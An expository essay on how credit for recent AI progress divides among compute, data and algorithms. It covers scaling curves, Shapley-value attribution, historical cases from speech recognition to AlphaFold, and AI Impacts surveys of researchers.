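# Which inputs drove recent AI progress: compute, data or AI research

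## Compute, data, algorithms and how credit is divided among them

Researchers usually attribute recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) to more computing power, more and better training data, and better methods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls these three inputs the "AI triad" and notes that each also needs skilled people. A government or company that wants to slow the development of dangerous capabilities has to choose what to limit, so it matters how much each input contributed. The answer depends heavily on what "contributed" means, because the inputs multiply one another's effects.

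### The inputs and where they come from

Compute is the amount of calculation a task uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training compute is the compute used in the training run that produces a given model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that training compute for the largest models was growing about fivefold a year and that the biggest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers also use compute to try out ideas, which is called experiment compute, and to serve customers. According to the same report, most of AI companies' spending on compute goes to research and development as a whole.

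Data is the text, images and other material a model learns from, and both its quantity and quality matter. Algorithms are the methods for building and training the model: its architecture (layout), the optimiser that adjusts it as it learns, and the rest of the training recipe.

Of the three inputs, algorithms owe the most to AI research. Much of the compute and data came from outside the field. AI developers usually use graphics processing units, chips that manufacturers first developed to draw images for video games, and the gains in these chips' speed depend on decades of work by the semiconductor industry. Developers took most of their text and pictures from the web, where people had posted them for their own reasons. Some scientific AI systems learned from databases that researchers in other sciences had built.

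AI research also includes work on the other two inputs, data and compute, such as filtering web text, removing duplicates and writing the software that keeps thousands of chips busy on a single job. The broader term is capabilities research, which means work that produces a more capable model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) use the term to cover experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI for these purposes.

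### How developers build and measure a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are the strengths of the connections between those units. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading design for language before 2017, reads text in order, one piece at a time, and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, uses a mechanism called attention to weigh how relevant the pieces of a passage are to one another, so chips can process them at the same time during training.

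Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text across a vast collection and picks up broad knowledge. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and reason at length. One post-training technique, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. In mathematics, for instance, a program can check the answer. Developers may also use distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation spreads capabilities cheaply, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that it cannot directly advance the frontier because it requires a stronger model that already exists.

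A study's choice of metric determines which of these stages it can measure. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text after the first stage, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A study that relies on it therefore misses whatever post-training adds. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on trends in AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. It captures more of what the finished model can do, but the score depends on which tests are included.

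### Scaling curves, compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

If a developer trains the same kind of model at several sizes and plots performance against training compute, the points tend to lie along a smooth line, the scaling curve. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each step along it multiplies compute by the same factor. For pretraining loss, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

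L = E + P/Nᵅ + Q/Dᵝ

In the equation L = E + P/N^α + Q/D^β, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and P, Q, α and β are constants that researchers fit to measurements. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a bigger compute budget allows a larger model, more training data or some of both.

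The compute-equivalent gain of an improved method is the factor by which training compute would have to grow, under the old method, to match its performance. A method that reaches the same loss with half the compute has a gain of 2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the combined compute-equivalent gain of all improvements since a reference date. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP using methods with a combined gain of 5 has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

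The compute-equivalent gain from a new method is simplest to calculate when the old and new curves are parallel. Suppose a capability score is S = k·log T + b, where T is training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates improvements that raise b from those that raise k. Raising b lifts the whole line, so the gain is the same at every scale. Raising k makes the line steeper. If the slope rises from k to k′ while b stays fixed, the old method needs T^(k′/k) compute to match the new method at T, so the gain is T^(k′/k − 1), which grows with T. Such an improvement is scale-dependent and may even reduce performance on small budgets, a case that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) includes in its definition of "compute-dependent" advances. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the gain as a function of compute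 instead of a single multiplier, and their experiments suggest that the step from LSTM to Transformer was scale-dependent.

The distinction matters because most studies don't measure better algorithms directly. They estimate how much capability the growth in compute should have produced and attribute the rest to better methods. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of growth that measured inputs don't explain. When a method is scale-dependent, this remainder grows whenever compute does. A company could keep the same method for years, only enlarge its training runs, and still appear to make algorithmic progress relative to the old baseline.

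*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that effective compute also doesn't distinguish between reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities and reaching new ones. For example, distillation can sharply cut the compute needed to match an existing strong model without letting the same budget produce a better one, as Epoch AI notes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

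### Algorithmic progress and software progress

Strictly speaking, algorithmic progress means improvement in architectures, optimisers and training methods. Software progress is broader and includes any improvement in algorithms or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. Many sources call this broader category "algorithmic progress" too, including Epoch AI, which acknowledges that the name is probably a misnomer.

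The confusion arises because better text and a method that learns more from each page have the same effect in the formula above. Either one can let a model reach a lower loss from the same quantity of text, as if the dataset were larger. Ho and colleagues say that their statistical model cannot separate the two effects. So when a study reports that "algorithms" save several-fold more compute each year, some unknown part of the saving may come from the work of people who clean, select or write training data.

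How studies count the compute behind distilled models can also shift credit. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI observes that studies typically count only the smaller model's compute and leave out the teacher's. Gains that came from the teacher's compute are then counted as software progress.

### Why shares of credit depend on the order of counting

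Suppose developers increase training compute 1,000-fold and also adopt a new method. The method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at the old scale and 20 at the new one, which corresponds to a scaling curve one third steeper. Together, the two changes increase effective compute by a factor of 1,000 × 20, or 20,000. How much of that increase came from compute?

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so shares can sum to 100%. The base-10 logarithm of 20,000 is about 4.30. The table divides this in three ways, with logarithms in brackets.

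| Order of counting | Compute contributes | Method contributes | Compute's share | Method's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first, method second | 1,000× (3.00) | 20× (1.30) | 70% | 30% |
| Method first, compute second | 10,000× (4.00) | 2× (0.30) | 93% | 7% |
| Average of both orders | (3.50) | (0.80) | 81% | 19% |

The rows describe the same history and differ only in which change is counted first. Counting compute first credits the method with 20×, its gain at the larger scale. Counting the method first credits it with only 2×, and credits compute with both its own 1,000× and the method's increase from 2× to 20×. That tenfold increase, 23% of the total on the log scale, needed both changes, so no measurement can assign it to one of them.

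The bottom row gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Three inputs have six possible orders. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applies the rule to algorithms, compute and data in image recognition, and Ho and colleagues apply it to language models. The rule treats the inputs evenly, and its shares always add up to the total. But splitting the disputed tenfold step evenly is a convention, so a share such as "81%" is not a physical quantity.

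The choice of unit affects the split as much as the order does. Measured in units of effective compute instead of their logarithms, compute's share in the same example is 5% when it comes first, more than 99.9% when it comes second, and about 52% on average. Ho and colleagues apply the Shapley rule to reductions in perplexity, which is calculated from loss, so their percentages may differ from shares of effective compute even for the same models.

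A company that tracks its own progress faces a smaller version of the problem. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a developer that trains with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. If the older methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the efficiency gain is about 3×. At the older, smaller scale, the newer methods might show a gain of only 2.5×. Davidson guesses that companies actually compare methods every few months, so compute grows little between comparisons and the distortion in their internal figures is small. The distortion can be larger in comparisons that span a decade, because compute grows much more in that time.

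### A share of past growth and the effect of losing an input

Policy-makers usually want to know what would have happened, or would happen now, without one of the inputs, which shares of credit don't measure. In the worked example, removing the new method leaves a gain of 1,000×, which is a loss of 30% of the growth on the log scale. Removing the extra compute leaves a gain of 2×, a loss of 93%. Unlike shares, which must add up to 100%, these losses add up to 123%, because each includes the part of the growth that needed both inputs.

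When both inputs are necessary, removing the growth in either one can eliminate 100% of the gain in capability. Cunningham and colleagues contrast two formulas for capability C, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. In the conventional formula, C = A × T, growth in either input alone raises capability. In the other, C = min(A, T) × T, where "min" takes the smaller of the two, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. In a third formula, C = min(A, T)², neither input can raise capability beyond the limit set by the other. If A and T start equal and both rise tenfold, C rises a hundredfold, but if only one rises, C does not change.

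| Formula | Both inputs rise | Compute stays fixed | Algorithms stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A × T | 100× | 10× | 10× |
| min(A, T) × T | 100× | no gain | 10× |
| min(A, T) × min(A, T) | 100× | no gain | no gain |

All three formulas produce the same history, so it is impossible to tell from the first column alone which of them is true, or whether a freeze on compute would halve the rate of progress (on the log scale) or end it. Answering that requires cases in which one input changed without the other, or experiments that vary them separately.

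Researchers would also respond to a shortage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have found methods that suit large training runs because its training runs kept growing. Under a long freeze, researchers would have reason to seek methods that work well on small budgets, as academic groups already do to some extent. Similarly, having fewer researchers might delay a discovery by some years rather than prevent it. The removal effects in the tables do not account for such responses, so they may overstate the long-run effect of a restriction.

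Surveys can ask directly about the effect of removing part of an input. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers how much less progress the field would have made over the previous decade if each input had been halved. Their answers are not directly comparable to Shapley shares.

### What a restriction on AI research could limit

"Limiting AI research" might mean limiting people and publication, experiment compute, or large training runs. The first covers how many researchers work on capabilities, how much AI assistance they have, and whether they may share what they find. Larsen and Dean list training compute, experiment compute, and human or automated labour among the inputs that a slowdown could reduce.

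A limit on researchers reduces the supply of new ideas but leaves existing methods in use. In the worked example, if the limit came early enough to prevent the new method, developers would still have their 1,000× gain from compute. Limits on publication mainly slow the spread of ideas, so they may hold back followers more than the group that made the discovery. They also leave rivals other routes, such as distilling a stronger model's outputs.

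Experiment compute matters to the extent that researchers must test ideas at scale to learn whether they work. Cunningham and colleagues list it as a possible bottleneck because, if ideas and experiments are strong complements, extra researchers, human or artificial, achieve little without more chips to test on. Gundlach and colleagues warn that scale-dependent methods can look unremarkable in small tests, so a compute shortage would make them harder to discover as well as to use.

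Small-scale research could continue under a cap on large training runs. In the worked example, the cap would hold the gain at 2× even though everyone knew the method. Anyone who later had the chips and permission to use them could get the remaining 10,000×. Such a cap can build up a hardware overhang, which is available computing power that current methods do not exploit. A new method or a lifted restriction could then bring a sudden jump.

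## Histories of speech recognition, image recognition, chess and protein folding

When compute, data and methods improve together, it is hard to tell what any one of them would have achieved alone. Histories of particular advances can help because they include periods when researchers had one but lacked another. For example, the mathematics behind IBM's speech recognition work was decades older than the digital text that made it useful. A historical explanation is more convincing if it identifies what earlier researchers lacked and gives some reason to think that getting it led to the advance.

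### Speech recognition and IBM's search for text

In 1952 Bell Labs released Audrey, the first working speech recognition system. It recognised spoken digits by turning the sound into numerical patterns and comparing them with a stored template for each word (Green 2026, reviewing Xiaochang Li's history of language processing, *Divination Engines*). J. R. Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, thought this kind of matching was inadequate. According to *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019), a conference abstract, he called in 1969 for a halt to all speech recognition research until computers had linguistic expertise comparable to a native speaker's. From 1971 the US defence research agency, DARPA, funded systems that contained explicit rules about grammar and meaning.

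IBM started a speech group at about the same time. Frederick Jelinek, who directed it, recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that only four of its early members knew anything about speech. The group looked for the most probable sequence of words given the recorded sound, instead of writing rules. Their main tool was the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unobserved states. Each state depends on the one before it and produces sounds with certain probabilities. A program can estimate those probabilities from examples without information about what the words mean, but it needs a great many examples.

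The mathematics came from outside AI. The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov developed the theory of Markov chains in 1906 and tested it in 1913 by predicting successive letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* (Li, introduction to *Divination Engines*, 2026). Claude Shannon later used Markov chains in his mathematical theory of communication. The basic idea was several decades old when Bell Labs built Audrey.

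Speech researchers mainly lacked computing power and digital text. Members of the IBM group told Li that they had more computing power than anyone else, and in *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future* (2024) Li judges that their supply of text was even more important. The text came from the US government's antitrust case against IBM, which lasted from 1969 to 1982. During the case, IBM filled a warehouse with keypunch operators, who typed more than 100,000 pages of witness testimony onto punched cards. The speech researchers reused this testimony as training data. It contained about 100 million words, an unprecedented amount at the time.

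Green quotes Li's finding that IBM adopted techniques that needed large amounts of data "before there was the data to implement them". The researchers' choice of method therefore created the demand for text that the lawsuit happened to meet. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, describing a research project on this history, gives the IBM group's guiding principle as "There's no data like more data." The company also had a commercial motive, since methods that used a lot of computation would help it sell powerful computers.

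The same text probably would not have rescued the rule-based systems, because their designers had no comparable way to turn 100 million words into better rules. The text was valuable in combination with the statistical method and computers fast enough to process it. Much of the gain therefore belongs to the disputed part described in the earlier worked example, which needed several changes at once. No laboratory had IBM's text without its computers, or the reverse, so the two can't be cleanly compared. Li's view that text mattered more also draws on interviews with the participants, who were looking back on their own success.

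The group's later work on translation is a better test of whether data could replace expertise. In 1988 IBM began to build a statistical translation system from the debates of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. None of the researchers spoke French. *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* (Ney, 2012) reports that the system did about as well as conventional ones such as Systran in a 1994 DARPA evaluation, although the group had results only for French into English. The researchers had very little of the knowledge that the conventional approach relied on, so the result supports the claim that data can substitute for linguistic expertise. It gives less support to the claim that data is superior, because the system did not outperform the conventional ones.

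The way funders measured success also favoured the statistical approach. DARPA introduced a system of shared tasks and standard scores that other researchers widely adopted. Green reports Li's argument that statistical methods spread partly because they produced the kind of system that "could be tested most effectively", and not only because they worked best. The shared tasks required shared data, which again came from elsewhere. For example, speakers in one series of speech collections in the early 1990s read text from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to the *January 2023 Newsletter* of the Linguistic Data Consortium, a distributor of language data.

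Extra data also had limits. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites two studies of programs that transcribed broadcast news. Multiplying the training data by a given factor reduced the error rate by about the same number of percentage points each time. Extrapolations from such results suggested that, with the methods of the early 2000s, eliminating errors would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings, which would have been very expensive to collect.

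### Image recognition and the 2012 ImageNet contest

In image recognition, historians put more weight on the lack of a suitable chip. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and an annual contest used it to compare programs that identify objects. In October 2012 a team led by Geoffrey Hinton won with a neural network now called AlexNet. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with about 25% for the other entrants.

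These figures come from a 2013 email by Yann LeCun, which Grace reproduces. LeCun, a pioneer of the type of network that Hinton's team used, called the method "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop (and a few tricks)". A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across a picture, so it can recognise an object wherever it appears. Backpropagation ("backprop") works out how much each parameter contributed to an error, so that training can adjust them all. LeCun attributed the victory to very efficient code for graphics processing units (GPUs), which let the team train a model in about a week on a single machine. The team then spent eight months trying out ways to improve the results.

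Backpropagation and deep convolutional networks were both decades old by 2012. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Deep convolutional networks appeared in 1982, and researchers combined them with backpropagation in 1989. Hooker argues that unsuitable hardware explains much of the long delay that followed. Ordinary processors, or CPUs, handle instructions one after another and exchange data with memory through a narrow channel. Training a neural network mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and many of these calculations can run at the same time. Researchers had pointed out the need for parallel hardware by the early 1980s.

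Many of the specialised machines that engineers built in the 1980s suited programs that manipulated logical statements, then the dominant approach to AI. Later chips for neural networks were promising but short-lived, because custom chips were expensive and had no consumer market to fund improvements. Video games provided that market for GPUs, which happened to be good at the parallel arithmetic that neural networks need. Hooker compares two efforts to train a network to recognise cats. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores, and a year later another group used two CPU cores and four GPUs.

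The comparison suggests that neural-network researchers lacked affordable computing of the right kind more than they lacked computing in general. Google could assemble 16,000 cores, but few university groups could. Cheap GPUs also made each experiment cheaper and faster. The eight months of trial and error that LeCun describes would have been much less productive if every attempt had taken a year. The chips therefore helped with both the experiments and the final training run, and a figure for the final run's compute alone would leave out the experiments.

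But suitable chips were not enough by themselves. Hooker cites work from 2004 and 2006 that already ran neural networks on GPUs, six to eight years before AlexNet. GPUs became faster in between, and LeCun also mentions the large dataset and the months of tuning in his email. He called the result a success of "big data".

How much credit ImageNet deserves depends on what AlexNet is compared with. Hinton's rivals in the contest also had ImageNet, so access to it cannot by itself explain his team's ten-point lead. But AlexNet had far more labelled pictures to learn from than the neural networks of 1989 did, and a large network needs them. The team's own additions are also hard to value. LeCun, who had helped to develop convolutional networks, may have had reason to stress how old the method was. Researchers would have to retrain the network without the "few tricks" to learn what they contributed.

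### Chess and Go

These questions are easier to quantify in games, because programs have played them for decades and their strength is simple to measure. Strength is usually measured by Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and estimates how good each resulting position is. With ten options per move, looking four moves ahead requires examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead requires a million. More compute lets the program search deeper, while better algorithms let it skip unpromising moves or judge positions more accurately.

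Grace wrote *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper's release note defines algorithmic progress as better performance on the same amount of hardware. Grace generally credited software with any improvement that faster hardware did not explain. Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Estimates of hardware's contribution varied widely but were consistent with about half of that gain. The split was similar for Go.

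The chess estimates rest partly on direct tests. In the 1970s one researcher played versions of the program Belle that differed only in speed against each other. Each extra level of search, which takes roughly six times the speed, added about 200 rating points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and fewer above that. In tests of software on equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 rated about 200 points above Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006.

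Other evidence is harder to interpret. In 2008 a Swedish rating list moved to faster computers and, at the same time, added a much stronger version of the chess program Rybka. The resulting jump in the top rating could be mistaken for the effect of hardware alone. To separate the two effects, Grace had to compare the jump with other rating lists, whose hardware had stayed the same.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, reached a much higher figure for chess. They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a straight line in each:

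performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Here b is the gain in performance from ten times as much computing power. They also reported R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. The table gives their results, and its last column shows how closely computing power correlated with the date.

| Task | Data points | Gain from 10× computing power | Variation in performance that computing power accounts for | Variation in computing power that the year accounts for |
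|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 74% |
| Weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | Error falls by about 0.3°F | 73–94% | 98% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85%, after removing the time trend | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 16% |

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields. But these percentages are R² values, which measure how closely the individual systems lie to the fitted line, not the share of improvement that came from computing power. In Go, computing power grew by about 0.29 powers of ten a year. At 246 points per power of ten, that comes to roughly 71 points a year, compared with an average improvement of 84, so the same data could support a share of about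 85% instead of 49%. This comparison is rough because the data on computing power begin only in 1990. The low R² for Go shows that programs with similar computing power often differed greatly in strength.

The same calculation partly reconciles the two studies of chess. Computing power for chess grew by 0.14 powers of ten a year, which would be worth about 34 Elo points. Thompson and colleagues put the average improvement from 1957 to 2019 at 37.6 points a year, so computing power would account for 90% of it. Grace's figure, for a different period and different rating lists, is 50 points a year, and the same 34 points would be 68% of that. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from different figures for how fast chess programs improved.

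A more serious problem is that the line includes only one input, computing power. Programmers also improved their algorithms over the same decades, and the year alone accounts for 88% of the variation in chess computing power. Any steady improvement in software would therefore look much like an effect of computing power. The chess measure is also flawed because it counts positions examined per second, which depends on how the program works as well as on the machine.

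Thompson and colleagues anticipate the objection about cause and effect, pointing out that engineers in these fields run experiments in which more computation leads to better results, and that organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars expecting it to. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't show how much of the historical improvement came from computing power alone. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the total implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

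Testing old programs on new machines, and new programs on old machines, avoids some of these difficulties. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, examined 200 million positions a second. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, so better software could have replaced a great deal of hardware. Old programs also play much better on modern machines. These results are consistent with large contributions from both software and hardware, which is why assigning a single percentage to either can mislead.

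In Go, the inputs also affected each other. Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move partly by playing out many simulated games, greatly improved Go programs starting in 2006. It also made good use of extra computing power, and in 2008 the developers of MoGo ran their program on supercomputers. Spending on Go hardware peaked then and again in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. A regression that includes only computing power would attribute to it much of the progress that the new search method made possible.

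### Optimisation, simulation and weather forecasting

Outside games, Grace found that algorithms had contributed between 50% and 100% as much as hardware in many of the areas studied, or between a third and a half of the total. The cleanest evidence came from CPLEX, a commercial program for optimisation problems such as production planning. Its developers ran versions from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 problems, apparently on the same hardware, and found that speed roughly doubled each year. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped up simulations of magnetic materials a thousandfold, and better algorithms sped them up a further ten-millionfold.

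Grace warns that people who publish such examples often choose them because progress was fast. Contests that fix their problems in advance are more reliable, and in contests for programs that solve logical puzzles, annual gains were much smaller, at around 5% to 15%. Thompson and Sherry (2022) similarly say in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* that earlier research often relied on inadequate data or narrow problems, so they surveyed 57 textbooks and 1,137 papers. Grace's findings are also old by the standards of machine learning. AI Impacts, a research group that hosts a summary of them, noted in 2017 that progress in the field had sped up since.

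The regressions by Thompson and colleagues leave out data as well as algorithms. Forecasters at the US weather agency cut their average error for temperatures three days ahead from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while their computing power grew enormously. But their forecasts also depend on observations from thousands of ground stations, ships and aircraft, and from satellites, which did not exist in 1956, when the computing records begin. Any accuracy gained from better observations as computing power grew is therefore counted as an effect of computing power.

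### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A moderate-sized protein might have 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, so a program cannot try them all. Research groups test their programs in a regular contest called CASP. The organisers release the sequence of molecules in each protein, the groups predict the shapes, and a score from 0 to 100 measures how well each prediction matches the shape found by experiment.

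DeepMind's AlphaFold systems, which made the best-known advance in protein folding, depended on genomic sequences and the Protein Data Bank, an archive of structures found by experiment. Biologists had built up these collections for their own research. The contest also depended on laboratory work, because the organisers needed measured structures to score predictions against.

The evidence on computing power is limited. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers from the contest but found the amount of computation for only five systems, including AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2. They had to estimate AlphaFold 1's computation by multiplying another program's by four, and they warn that this may leave out much of its training. Across the five systems, whose computation spanned a 100,000-fold range, a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 6.7 points.

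The 87% in the table is weak evidence because a line can easily fit five points closely. The fit also can't separate the contribution of computation from that of a new architecture, since AlphaFold 2 changed both at once. A better test would train the older architecture with the newer system's computation and data, and the newer architecture with the older system's. Thompson and colleagues report a second analysis that also supports a role for computing power, but it doesn't establish that its share was 87%.

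### What came from outside AI research

The cases have one clear thing in common. AI researchers relied on materials that other people had made for other purposes.

| Advance | From outside AI research | From AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| IBM speech recognition | Markov's probability theory, commercial computers, testimony from a lawsuit | A statistical recogniser that learned from recordings and text |
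| IBM translation | Bilingual records of the Canadian parliament | A way to learn translation without linguistic rules |
| AlexNet | Graphics chips for games | Neural-network methods, fast GPU code, eight months of tuning |
| AlphaFold | Structures from laboratory experiments, genomic sequences | The network and its training |

A limit on AI researchers could have delayed the people who recognised that typed testimony and graphics cards were useful for AI, though IBM would still have typed up the testimony and game players would still have bought the cards. Adapting such resources to AI often took substantial work. In Hooker's examples, researchers ran neural networks on GPUs for years before the 2012 contest.

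Outside contributions have also become less independent of AI. In 2012, graphics chips happened to suit neural networks. By 2020, as Hooker describes, companies were designing chips specifically for neural network calculations because the technology had become profitable. Hardware improvements since then are partly a result of earlier success in AI research, so it is harder to count the two as separate causes.

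### Compute, data or a good match with hardware

Commentators have drawn three broad lessons from histories like these. One is that progress comes mainly from compute, as the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued in his well-known 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Chess and speech recognition seem to fit this view. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, and IBM's speech group used computation-heavy statistical methods to outperform rivals who wrote down linguistic knowledge. Regressions by Thompson and colleagues also suggest that steady progress requires exponential growth in computing power.

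However, the chess program that could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 personal computer shows that a better method can greatly reduce the hardware needed. IBM's computers would have achieved little in speech recognition without text to train on. Methods that can use more compute also come from research, as Monte Carlo tree search did in Go. The compute view is stronger as advice to pursue methods that keep improving as computers do than as a way to divide credit between compute and research, because the benefit comes from compute and the method together.

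Hooker raised a different doubt in 2020, about whether developers could keep enlarging their models. Between two successive image networks, the number of parameters had increased from 21.8 million to 41.1 million, but accuracy had risen only from 78.8% to 80%. Developers have since kept enlarging their training runs and the models have kept improving, which answers part of this doubt.

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Alexander Wissner-Gross ranks data as the most important input. The long delay between the invention of the methods and their success supports this view, if the successes came soon after suitable datasets became available. Li's *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future* notes that Google researchers expressed a similar opinion in 2009, citing speech recognition as proof that a simple model with plenty of data beats a sophisticated one with less.

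But timing is weak evidence. IBM's researchers chose their method first and then looked for text, so the dataset was partly a consequence of the method. Researchers also tend to build datasets when they expect to be able to use them. The length of a delay also depends on which date one picks for the method. AlexNet came 49 years after the first version of backpropagation in 1963, but only 23 years after backpropagation was combined with convolutional networks in 1989. GPUs could also explain AlexNet's timing, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether a lack of chips or a lack of images had been holding the field back.

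Hooker's own explanation is the "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, including programming languages, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Until the mid-1990s, for example, AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Hooker adds that a breakthrough usually needs several things to go right at once, so one missing element can stop it. This resembles the earlier formula in which capability depends on the scarcer of two inputs.

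Suitable hardware may be necessary for an idea to succeed, but it is not sufficient. Logical approaches to AI had suitable languages and even specialised machines in the 1980s, and neural networks still overtook them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also shape hardware, by developing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available and so creating a market for those chips. The hardware lottery can speed up progress as well as delay it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives AlexNet as a case in which existing chips concentrated effort on an approach that was ready to work.

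All three lessons can be true of the same event. If AlexNet needed fast chips, many labelled pictures and a trainable network, removing any one of them would have prevented it. Historians tend to credit whichever arrived last, because its arrival coincides with the breakthrough. This resembles the effect of counting an input last in the worked example. For someone deciding what to restrict, it is more useful to know which ingredient would be hardest to replace than which arrived last.

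### The missing failures

Histories of success are a poor guide to which inputs tend to produce breakthroughs, because they leave out most of the attempts that failed. To know whether large datasets tend to produce breakthroughs, we would also need to count the large datasets that didn't. Likewise, a list of old ideas that succeeded on new chips is little help in estimating the chance that a given old idea will succeed. Few people write histories of the failures, and the records needed to write them are often missing. Even in a well-documented scientific contest, only about one in forty papers on protein folding yielded usable figures for computation.

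When failures do appear in the record, their causes are often unclear. Capsule networks, an image recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on chips built for standard neural networks. Their limited success might mean that the idea was weak, or that the available chips were too slow to test it properly. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The same uncertainty applies to the neural-network chips of the 1990s, whose developers ran out of money before they could find out how well the approach would work.

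Repeated discoveries are one clue to the effect of having fewer researchers. By Hooker's account, different people arrived at backpropagation in 1963, 1976 and 1988, so the field would probably still have had it if any one of them had been missing. Charles Babbage's work suggests that missing tools can delay progress for a long time. He designed a programmable computer in 1837 but could not get sufficiently precise parts, and others had to rediscover its main principles about a century later.

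## What AI researchers and forecasters say when asked

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences to estimate how AI progress over the previous decade would have differed with fewer researchers or more expensive chips. Individual researchers and executives have also published estimates of the contribution of better algorithms, usually as a yearly multiplier or a share of total progress.

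### The question about halved inputs

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) told respondents to think of progress in AI capabilities "as you naturally conceive of it". It then gave each respondent a random three of five imagined histories of the past decade and asked, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" Respondents answered with a percentage. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) used almost the same wording.

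| Input | Imagined change | Answers in 2016 | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | "only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI research" | 71 | 30% less progress | 25% less |
| Cost of computing | Hardware became 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times | 64 | 50% less | 60% less |
| Training data | Half as much effort went into "increasing the size and availability of training datasets" | 71 | 40% less | 50% less |
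| Funding | "AI research had half as much funding", in universities and companies | 68 | 40% less | 35% less |
| Algorithms | "half as much progress in AI algorithms" | 59 | 50% less | 50% less |

The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, each of whom saw only some of its questions. No median moved by more than ten percentage points between 2016 and 2022. Only 59 to 71 people answered each part in 2016, so shifts of this size could easily be due to chance.

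*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the much larger 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. They again expected cheaper computing to have mattered most, and expected the smallest losses from halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress. Researcher effort came last or close to last in all three waves, while algorithms fell from joint first in 2016 to the bottom two in 2023. AI Impacts had widened the survey from two conferences to six publication venues, but respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the rest wherever the researchers checked. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a fourth wave in 2024.

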